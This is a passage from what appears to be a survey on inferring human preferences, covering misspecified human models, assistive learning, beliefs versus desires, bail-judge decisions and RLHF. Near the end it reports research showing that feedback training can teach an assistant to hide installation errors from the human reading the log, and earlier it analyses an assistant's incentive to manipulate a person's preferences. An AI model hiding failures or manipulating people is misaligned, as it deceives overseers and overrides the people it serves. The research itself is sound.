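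### Small errors in the human model

Assumptions of this kind will never be exactly right, so it matters how wrong they can be before the assistant misjudges what the person wants. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models of human behavior, assuming unlimited data.

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to inaccuracy if the assistant only needs to know the best policy for the environment it observed. The person only has to take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The short-sighted Ada does not meet this condition. At a 0.15 chance of rain, she leaves the umbrella on 56% of mornings, although her average loss is 1.5 if she leaves it and 1 if she carries it. If the assistant needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. The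 model of a person who never errs is not robust to any inaccuracy.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions, whereas earlier work classed them only as equivalent or not. The distance runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Even the slightest error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

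Ada's coffee shows how this can happen. Suppose the shaping potential Φ for having ground coffee in the kitchen is 1,000 instead of 5. With γ at 0.9, the reward for grinding becomes −1 + 900 = 899 and the reward for drinking becomes 10 − 1,000 = −990. Grinding and then drinking is still worth 899 − 0.9 × 990 = 8. But if Ada's real discount factor is 0.91 and the assistant later plans with that, the same two steps are worth 899 − 0.91 × 990 = −1.9, and the assistant stops making coffee.

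A reward of −990 for drinking coffee is implausible, so a sensible prior would prevent this failure. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

They also proved that tiny departures from the assumed behaviour can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. This holds for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann model. The effect is easiest to see when a person is nearly indifferent. If Ada takes the umbrella on 50.1% of mornings, a slight bias or a slightly unrepresentative record could make it look like 49.9%, which reverses her apparent preference. This mistake would do almost no harm to a Boltzmann-rational Ada with a known β. The distance measure doesn't reflect this, because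 it compares only the direction of preferences and not their strength.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that small, maliciously chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, better models of people reliably give better estimates of what they want. They tested this on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate question these conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Another is a technical condition on the shape of the model, and Hong and Bhatia don't establish whether it typically holds.

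An assistant that correctly models a person's bias can even learn more from her than from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she likes better. An optimist takes the risk and heads for her preferred reward.

### How far ahead people look

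Short-sightedness is one of the easier biases to build into a model of human decisions. The Google Maps study did so with its ten-step limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of steps depend on the situation because, for example, people plan less far ahead under time pressure.

Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in a game about crossing a busy road. Another network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The researchers fitted the model to data from 52 people playing the road-crossing game and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway, then tested it on new traffic scenarios. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's.

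| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing game, most of the improvement over standard IRL came from limiting the planning depth at all, while in the overtaking game most came from letting the depth vary. Behaviour cloning still predicted people best in both games.

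A more realistic planner made the model noticeably better at predicting people without greatly changing its account of what they wanted. The new method's inferred rewards correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 on average in one game and 0.86 in the other, about as closely as rewards from two training runs of the same method.

It is also unclear whether the inferred depths measure real foresight. More anxious participants had less variable depths, but the correlation weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for how well people played. In the overtaking game, a measure of how people's depth shifted near other cars correlated with impulsivity but varied considerably between training runs. The researchers suggest testing the depths directly by putting people under time pressure and checking whether the inferred depth falls.

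### Helping someone who is still learning

All these models assume that the person knows what she likes, even if she pursues it badly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error, someone repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward. In the assistive version, the human asks the assistant for an option, and the assistant decides which one she gets. She experiences the reward, but the assistant never sees it.

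An assistant can easily help a human who already knows what she likes. If she asks for the best option more often than any other, the assistant can always provide whatever she has asked for most so far, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they interact.

The same assistant can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Say Ada knows that she enjoys 60% of her cups of green tea. She has never had oolong, which she would enjoy 80% of the time. She dislikes her first cup of oolong, so she goes back to green. On her own, she might still pick one of the two teas at random on one day in ten. She would then have oolong on one day in twenty until she discovered that she preferred it, and after that she would enjoy about 79% of her cups. But if the assistant takes over after the first week and serves whatever she has asked for most, it treats her occasional request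 for oolong as a mistake and brings green tea. She never tries oolong again, so she continues to enjoy only 60% of her cups.

The paper proves a version of this for a person who always asks for the option that has done best so far. She could also get stuck without an assistant, but a better assistant would get her unstuck by serving each tea now and then, less and less often over time, and otherwise serving what she had asked for most. If she usually asks for whatever has done best, the two of them eventually settle on the right tea.

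In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the researchers trained neural networks to assist people who used various learning strategies. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward, compared with the person choosing alone.

| How the person learns | Assistant models her learning correctly | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what has done best, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
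| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Uses a near-optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

If an assistant assumes that a learner already knows her preferences, its estimate of them can also be worse than if it had ignored her choices. This happened after five choices for three of the five strategies.

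The person who switches after every bad result is a poor learner, because she keeps abandoning good options after bad luck. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, since she asks for the same thing again only if she enjoyed it. It can then track how well each option has done and use the best known strategy to choose for her. The paper proves that together they can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly. In the simulations, they fell short of always having the best option by a total of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the near-optimal learner on her own.

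How well the assistant can do depends on how much the person's requests reveal. To find the best of 16 teas 90% of the time, an assistant needs at least 0.9 × log₂ 16 − 1 = 2.6 bits from those requests. Across 12 strategies in the simulations, those that revealed more had better results with an assistant, with a correlation of −0.82 between the information revealed and the reward missed. This advantage is smaller if the person has to drink every tea she requests while the assistant watches.

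Lawrence Chan, the paper's lead author, reviewed it critically in 2026. Chan still thought that people often discover their preferences only through experience, and that assistants should account for this. But the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The simulated people follow textbook strategies, and the assistants' policies come from a neural network trained by trial and error, so the paper gives little guidance on how to build learning into a practical algorithm. Chan would have replaced several of the theorems with an experiment on real people, and considers it fairly obvious that an informative human helps. The result about lasting harm is the strongest, though it is unknown how often such harm would happen to real tea drinkers.

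### Inferring a learner's preferences

An assistant that has only a record of a person's past decisions can't influence how the person learned. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who was learning throughout. The observer sees her choices but not her rewards, and makes a new estimate of her reward function after each choice. How accurate these estimates can be depends on how she learns.

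First, suppose only that she is a no-regret learner, which means that she learns well enough in the long run. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best option every time. With rewards between 0 and 1, her regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T, so the average reward she misses per choice shrinks towards zero.

The observer can guess that her best option is whatever she chose last. Someone who acted on these guesses would fall short of the best option by at most 1 + f(T) in total. The first guess falls short by at most 1, and each later guess repeats her previous choice, so it falls short by the same amount as that choice did. If f(T) is √T, for example, the total shortfall over 10,000 choices is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. When the best action depends on the state, the observer remembers her last action in each state,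 and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

In general, an observer cannot recover the reward function itself. Suppose Ada chooses green tea on the first day and never tries anything else. She has no regret whether green is the only tea she likes or she likes all teas equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, so no observer can tell them apart, and for any method there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. The error matters if the shop runs out of green tea, because the observer doesn't know whether Ada would like another kind.

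The second kind of learner is more informative. She follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge on the truth. More precisely, the sum of her largest error at each step over T steps grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1. Because she never completely stops choosing the options she likes less, the observer can learn about those too.

In this case, averaging works. The observer counts how often Ada has chosen each option and treats the shares as if she had known her preferences all along. If β is 1 and her last 100 cups were 60 green, 30 oolong and 10 mint, it infers that green is worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than oolong and log(60/10) = 1.79 more than mint. The average includes her early, ill-informed choices, but their influence fades as the record grows. If her total error grows as √T, so does the observer's, apart from a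 logarithmic factor, and its average error shrinks towards zero. A similar result holds when there are several states.

The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and the observer learns only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, which could take a long time in a large tea shop. It is also weak for options she rarely chooses.

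Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better algorithm exists for this kind of learner. It would predict her eventual choice probabilities with a total error of at most order β√(nT), where n is the number of options, and with no extra penalty for rare choices. They conjecture a similar bound for several states. Proving either conjecture would also give a guarantee about finding her best option, which they list as an open problem. The averaging result already implies a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the option with the highest estimated reward is at most 2e worse than the best option.

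These results depend on nobody interfering with Ada's learning. An assistant that served her last choice every day would match her at first, but she would then have no new experiences to learn from.

### Preferences that change

A learner's true preferences stay fixed while she learns what they are. But a person's preferences can also change, and an assistant can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a dynamic reward MDP, in which θ can change over time and the assistant's actions can affect how it changes. The same event can then be good by the person's current preferences but bad by those she will have next month.

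Suppose Ada gets 6 units of enjoyment from a tea and 4 from a cola. If the assistant served her cola for a month, she would then get 8 from a cola and only 3 from a tea. An assistant that maximises her enjoyment at the time of drinking should serve cola, because 8 is more than 6 and the gain will eventually make up for the first month. One that follows her present preferences should serve tea. This rule protects her from the cola, but it would also have kept her from acquiring a taste for olives. A third assistant might change her preferences only if she would approve both before and after the change, which would rule out most of the ways people's tastes develop.

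*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of what an assistant should aim for when a person's preferences can change and the assistant can influence them. Each definition either may allow undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that, in this setting, existing methods of training AI systems to do what people want may systematically reward questionable influence.

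Uncertainty about what a person wants doesn't remove this incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that is almost sure a person's original preferences are the ones that count, but gives a small probability, say 5%, to the new ones counting if it changes her. If it leaves her alone, she gets 10 on a scale that goes up to 100. If it makes her very easy to please, she gets 100 by her new preferences and 8 by her old ones. The expected value of changing her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, more than the 10 from leaving her alone, so the assistant changes her.

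Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism can at least describe what has gone wrong, by treating her original reward function as the real one and her new behaviour as a very bad way of pursuing it. But by the same standard, an assistant that fails to cure someone's ordinary irrationality is also overriding that person's preferences, and taking control away from an irrational person can count as an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have no way yet to express ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

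The record may not show whether someone's preferences changed. If Ada drank tea last year and asks for cola every day now, she may have discovered a taste she always had, or a month of free cola may have created it. Her choices look the same in both cases. The assistant would be more likely to tell them apart if its record also included what it had served her.

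## When the assistant did not see what the person saw

Suppose Ada's record shows that she took her umbrella on half of all mornings, but nobody kept the forecasts. Suppose also that the forecast in her home town is the same every day. Her w might be 2 and the chance of rain 0.5, or her w might be 10 and the chance of rain 0.1. With β = 1, she takes the umbrella with probability σ(pw − 1), which is σ(0) = 0.5 in both cases.

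She then visits a town where the chance of rain is 0.3, and the assistant packs her bag. Without the umbrella, the first Ada's expected loss is 0.6 and the second's is 3. Carrying it is a loss of 1 for either of them, so the assistant should leave it out for the first and pack it for the second. The assistant could not tell which one she is from a longer record of her choices at home, because those choices depend only on the product pw. In the earlier example, it could infer w = 10 from a rate of 74% only because it knew how often each forecast occurred.

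Any choice under uncertainty reflects both beliefs and preferences. Martin and Marx proved in 2021 that an observer cannot separate the two using a standard kind of experimental data. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, explains that such results arise when every known feature of a decision may affect both what the person believes and how much she minds each outcome. To separate beliefs from preferences, an observer needs something that affects only one of them.

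### Separating beliefs from preferences

On some mornings Ada carries a library book, which would cost her 5 to replace if rain ruined it. The book increases what she loses if she gets soaked but doesn't change the weather, so on those mornings she takes the umbrella with probability σ(p(w + 5) − 1). The extra 5 makes more difference if she thinks rain is likely. The assistant could also look up how often it rained, or ask her what she expected.

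| Evidence | w = 2, chance of rain 0.5 | w = 10, chance of rain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella on ordinary days | 50% | 50% |
| Takes it when carrying the book | 92% | 62% |
| Days with rain | 50% | 10% |
| Says the chance of rain is | one in two | one in ten |

The assistant can learn from the book only if it knows how much Ada would mind losing it, and from her answer only if she is honest. It can infer what she believed from the weather record only if her beliefs were accurate. Suppose her weather app reports half the true chance of rain. It rains on 20% of days, but she believes the chance is 0.1, and with w = 10 she takes the umbrella half the time. An assistant that assumes her beliefs are accurate will infer w = 5. It will then fail to pack the umbrella on a day with a 0.15 chance of rain, when it should.

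Researchers can control the signals in a laboratory. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which events could happen at either of two locations, and people learned the timing over many trials. Their changing beliefs determined where they looked. Since the experimenters choose the timing, they can calculate what a participant ought to believe at each moment.

### An expert who acts on beliefs

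When Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998, the inputs he listed included a record of what the agent had sensed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses such a record to extend Ng and Russell's method to experts who cannot see the whole state. Its algorithms require a model of how the world works and of how likely each observation is in each state.

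1. Start with the expert's initial belief and update it by Bayes' rule after each recorded action and observation. This reconstructs what she believed at every step.
2. Guess a reward function, written as a weighted sum of known features, and solve the POMDP to find its best policy.
3. Compare the average discounted features that the expert collects with those that this policy collects. The features of an action at a given belief are an average over the states she thinks possible.
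4. Choose new weights that put the expert as far as possible ahead of every policy found so far, and go back to step 2. Stop when no weights put her clearly ahead.

A classic test problem shows why the expert's beliefs matter. She stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. She loses 100 points if she opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if she opens the other. She can also listen, which loses her 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, she thinks the tiger is there with probability 0.85, so the expected value of opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected value to 6.7, so she opens the right-hand door. An algorithm that assumed she could see through the doors might infer that she enjoys listening, because she keeps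 doing it when she could collect the prize at once.

Choi and Kim gave their three algorithms 2,000 recorded runs of the tiger problem. The expert's policy was worth 1.93. Two algorithms found reward functions whose best policies were also worth 1.93, and the third reached 1.79. These reward functions need not match the true one. In a related experiment that started from the expert's complete policy, the learned reward for the safe door was equivalent to 5.68 instead of 10, but it led to the same behaviour.

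The method did worse on a larger problem with 129 states, in which a rover had to decide which rocks were worth sampling. When the reward had a separate weight for each combination of state and action, the expert's policy had a value of 21.1, while the three learned policies had values of 19.1, 17.8 and −26.4. The worst one took more than eight hours to compute. Across the experiments, the algorithms spent about 79% of their time solving POMDPs for candidate reward functions.

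### A mistaken picture of the world

Unlike Choi and Kim's expert, Ada misunderstands her world because her weather app is faulty. Inverse rational control allows for such mistakes by assuming that a person acts optimally according to her own model of the world, which may be wrong. The goal is to infer that model along with her rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) develops a version for neuroscience, where researchers want to know what an animal believes while it performs a task.

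One method starts with a family of possible agents, each described by a few numbers for what the agent wants, how it thinks its actions affect the world and how reliable it takes its senses to be. It trains a neural network to act well for every agent in the family, taking these numbers as an input, and then searches for the numbers that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Training the network once avoids solving a new POMDP for every candidate, which is the slow step in Choi and Kim's method.

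The researcher sees where the agent went but not what it sensed. Ideally, the method would consider every sequence of observations the agent might have had. To save time, Daptardar and colleagues use only the most probable observation at each step and calculate the agent's beliefs from those.

The method was tested on simulated agents playing a game designed for animals. The player steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes only briefly, and earns a reward for stopping close enough. It must estimate its own position from noisy signals of its movement. In a one-dimensional version, the true settings of almost every agent fell within the method's 95% confidence intervals. In a two-dimensional version, the method's estimates of the agents' beliefs closely followed their actual beliefs.

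The method recovered two settings, how strongly the controls moved the agent and how much noise disturbed its movement. This tests the method's ability to infer an agent's model of the world more than its rewards. The simulated agents also came from the family that the method assumed, and a real animal might not.

Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that finding both the model and the rewards is in general impossible without further constraints. Even with the true forecasts, the assistant could not distinguish an Ada with w = 10 whose app halves every forecast from the short-sighted Ada who gave half weight to later discomfort. But the Ada with the bad app needs a better forecast, while the short-sighted Ada already has an accurate one and may need the umbrella put in her bag.

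### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An assistant can infer what Ada believed and what she wanted together, by giving a probability to every combination of the two. Suppose it starts with even odds on w = 2 and w = 10, and on forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5, then sees her leave without the umbrella. It multiplies each combination's starting probability by the chance that she would leave the umbrella behind if that combination were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1, to get the following.

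| | Forecast 0.1 | Forecast 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| w = 10 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

(The figures in the first row do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Her choice is evidence both that she doesn't much mind rain and that she expected a dry day. Either could explain the choice, so evidence for one weakens the case for the other. If the assistant later learns that the forecast was 0.5, the probability of w = 10 drops from 0.30 to 0.03. If the forecast was 0.1, it rises to 0.42. An assistant that had replaced the table with a single best guess about the forecast could not make these corrections.

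People do something like this whenever they explain each other's behaviour. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives a mathematical model of how people attribute beliefs and desires jointly. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the person perceived. This is useful because an observer can often see what was in someone's view. If Ada walked past a window streaming with rain and still left her umbrella, the assistant can nearly rule out the column for a forecast of 0.1, which makes w = 10 very unlikely.

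Joint inference does not solve the original problem of the missing forecasts. If every morning had the same unknown forecast and Ada took the umbrella half the time, the assistant would eventually rule out two of the four combinations. The other two (w = 2 with a forecast of 0.5, and w = 10 with a forecast of 0.1) would stay equally likely however long the record became. The assistant would at least recognize its uncertainty and could ask her.

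### Missing steps and traces

Sometimes the assistant misses part of what the person did as well as what she saw. Of her three routes to work, Ada takes the main road on 50% of days, the park on 40% and the ring road on 10%. Suppose cameras cover the two roads but not the park. If the assistant uses only the recorded walks, the main road's share rises to 83%, the ring road's to 17%, and Ada appears never to walk through the park. A maximum-entropy algorithm would infer that she avoids it. The assistant should instead infer that she came through the park whenever she arrived at work without passing a camera.

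If the ring road has no camera either, each unseen walk could have been on either of two routes. A common approach is to split each unseen walk between the possible routes in proportion to their probability under the current estimate of θ, then update θ and repeat. This works well when other evidence favours one route. Here no evidence does, because both routes are 3 km long, so even her arrival time doesn't distinguish them. An algorithm that starts with the two routes equally likely will assign 25% of her walks to each and keep that split, however many walks are in the data.

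Mud on a person's shoes could help an assistant infer what she saw. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger point out in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* that people often infer the state of mind of someone whose behaviour they never saw. For example, a chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry.

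In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues applied this idea to a robot that arrives in a room where people have been living. A vase stands unbroken in the middle of the floor. If the people didn't care about the vase, someone walking straight across the room would probably have knocked it over. The robot can therefore infer that they want the vase intact, even though it never saw them walk around it.

To do this, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state s:

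P(s | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

The sum covers every history of T steps that ends in s. There are usually too many histories to list, so an algorithm works forwards one step at a time, keeping only the probability of reaching each state. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about θ. The robot needs a model of the human, a model of how vases break, and a value for T.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 5% of trips across the room, and someone who does care breaks it on 0.1%. The robot starts with even odds that the person cares.

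| Trips assumed (T) | Vase survives if nobody cares | Vase survives if people care | P(people care) given that it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The vase can be worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence, depending on how long the robot assumes it has been there. If someone delivered it this morning, a robot that assumes 100 trips will be almost certain for no good reason. A robot that assumes too short a history will ignore good evidence and may knock the vase over. Like the robot, a person who judges an assistant's work by its results has to guess what happened from what is left.

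### Bail judges

Decisions are hard to judge when an observer lacks information that the decision-maker had. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines judges' written reasons for decisions in Harris County, Texas. Some of the cases had errors in the forms. In others, the judge knew about crimes in other counties or details that came up only at the hearing. One judge released a defendant on a personal bond partly because the defendant had already been in custody elsewhere, which the court data didn't show.

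Unrecorded information isn't always useful. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that judges respond to irrelevant cues in the courtroom. The paper also explains why an observer can't simply compare defendants with similar files. If a judge jailed one person and released another partly because of something she saw, the second person's behaviour is a poor guide to what the first would have done.

Rambachan asked whether an observer can still detect mistakes. In New York City, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk she estimates to be below some threshold. The threshold reflects her preferences, namely how bad she thinks it is to release someone who fails to appear compared with detaining someone who would have appeared. If her beliefs are accurate,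 the people she releases will fail to appear at a rate no higher than the threshold, and the people she detains would have failed to appear at a rate no lower than it. This holds whatever she learned in the courtroom, because her risk estimates already include her private information.

The same reasoning can narrow down Ada's w without the forecasts. Suppose she makes no mistakes and her beliefs are accurate, so she takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1/w. If it rained on 8% of the days when she left it at home and 45% of the days when she took it, then 1/w lies between 0.08 and 0.45, so w lies between about 2.2 and 12.5.

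The test looks for cases where a judge released a riskier group of defendants and detained a less risky one. Suppose the defendants with long records whom she released failed to appear 40% of the time, while those with short records whom she detained would have failed to appear at most 25% of the time. She could have done better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second. No single risk threshold can explain her decisions, even if she had private information.

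Rambachan proves that this test needs two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a defendant's history of missing court, affect the judge's estimate of risk but not her threshold. If every characteristic could affect the threshold, a judge who detained low-risk people might have different standards for them. The second is some limit on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. Without that limit, the judge might have seen something in the courtroom from which she knew exactly who would come back.

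The limit comes from random variation in which judge a defendant gets. New York assigns judges to shifts by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a certain group, and 18% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. Even if the 10% she detained would all have failed to appear, the rate for the group can't exceed 28%. Now suppose a stricter judge releases 70% of a similar group, and 10% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. At most another 18% of the group would have failed to appear if she had released everyone, which is 60% of the 30% she detained.

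Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York between 2008 and 2013. Each judge made at least 5,000 decisions, for a total of 243,118. An algorithm trained on other judges' cases sorted the defendants into ten risk levels. The test then compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half. The table shows how many judges failed after a correction for testing 25 judges at once.

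| What may affect a judge's threshold | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 |

The main result of the published version (2024) is that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is a lower bound because judges who pass the test may still make mistakes it can't detect. A judge who fails may also have a good reason that the assumptions exclude. For example, she might accept a higher risk when detention would leave a defendant's children without a carer, which would reflect her preferences rather than a mistake about risk.

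The judges who failed acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less than they did. Rambachan estimated that replacing these judges with an algorithm only for defendants at those two extremes would never lower a worst-case measure of social welfare and could raise it by up to 20%, depending on how bad it is to detain someone unnecessarily. Replacing the judges in every case could lower it by up to 25%, possibly because they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. An assistant could similarly overrule Ada only where her record shows mistakes that neither her preferences nor anything she saw could explain.

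### Motives, reasons and new situations

Even an observer who sees the whole situation may be unable to tell why someone acted. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested this with AI agents, so that guesses about why they acted could be checked against their instructions. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, played characters exploring a grid and meeting other travellers. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil", rather than beliefs about facts.

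The researchers kept only the 10,338 episodes in which the model had acted in character, then trained classifiers to identify the characters from their behaviour. The classifiers identified a character's motivation 98 to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best classifier identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Someone who wants wealth keeps collecting valuable things, but a character might help a stranger out of compassion or because the rules require it. Harmful behaviour had fewer explanations, and the best classifier recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time.

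When other language models played the same characters, accuracy fell to between 59 and 64% for motivations and between 11 and 22% for moral outlooks. A method that works almost perfectly on one agent's record can therefore fail on another's.

Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is harder still, because its choices will depend on beliefs it had no reason to act on before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far a record of past behaviour can narrow down these choices. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the old environment. They also assume that the observer can see how much utility each outcome gave the agent, which is more than an assistant usually knows about a person.

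In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Half of them are healthy after treatment A, and all of them are healthy after treatment B. Doctors then start also giving everyone a drug that produces this same blood pressure. The record has no data on how either treatment works at this blood pressure for the other three in five patients.

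The system might believe that B would work for all of these patients and A for none. B would then leave all patients healthy and A only one in five, an advantage for B of 0.8. Or it might believe the reverse, which would leave two in five healthy with B and four in five with A, so B's advantage would be −0.4. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the system has done, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

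The observer can make this prediction if the new situation was common in the old environment. If nine in ten patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same results, B would leave at least 90% of all patients healthy and A at most 55%, so the observer could rule out A. Records from several environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, not how, no record can rule out any decision.

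They also consider a system that pursues its own idea of health instead of the one the observer measures. If the system agrees that a patient is healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement shows it, the lower limit on B's advantage in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

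## Feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

Sometimes the person has the incomplete view. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the viewers sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand was holding it. Their approval, like Ada's choice about her umbrella, depended on what they believed as well as what they wanted.

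Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, infers a reward function from decisions like these. People see two pieces of AI behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function that makes their choices probable, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI system to earn as much of that reward as possible. The usual human model is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Someone comparing two runs, s and s′, prefers the first with probability

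P(s over s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where the return G is the total discounted reward of a run. If β is known, each probability reveals the difference between two returns. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine G up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

### Judging by the log

That argument assumes that people see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what changes when they don't. They describe the human with a belief matrix B, which has a row for everything she might observe and a column for every possible run. Each entry is the probability she gives to that run after that observation. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives BG, the return she expects after each observation, and she compares observations o and o′ on that basis:

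P(o over o′) = σ(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

The standard algorithm leaves B out. If each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns an apparent return, G_obs, equal to (BG)(o), where o is what the human saw of the run. Training then maximises the average apparent return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The human sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so if the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, with a further penalty if the assistant hid it.

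The other numbers here are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose the penalty for hiding a failure is 3, and the human sees a log with only the drivers and thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure. She then values the log at 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (1 − 5 − 3) = −1. She values a log with an error message at 1 − 5 = −4, so she prefers the log without one.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 25% suspicion | Apparent value, 75% suspicion |
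|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Stops | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 60% | Installs CUDA openly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | Installs CUDA, hiding errors | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 20% | Stops | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 20% | Installs CUDA openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | Installs CUDA, hiding errors | −3.4 | 1.4 | −1.8 |

When CUDA has a 60% chance of installing, the assistant should install it openly. If the human is trusting, training teaches the assistant to hide errors instead, because hiding them looks worth 6.2 to the human. If the human's suspicion is above 5/8, training teaches the assistant to install CUDA openly.

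When CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but it won't learn to, however suspicious the person giving feedback is. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so on average it always looks better than stopping. More suspicion only changes which mistake the assistant learns. At 75% suspicion, it attempts the installation, which will probably fail, and leaves errors visible to show that it isn't hiding anything.

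### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

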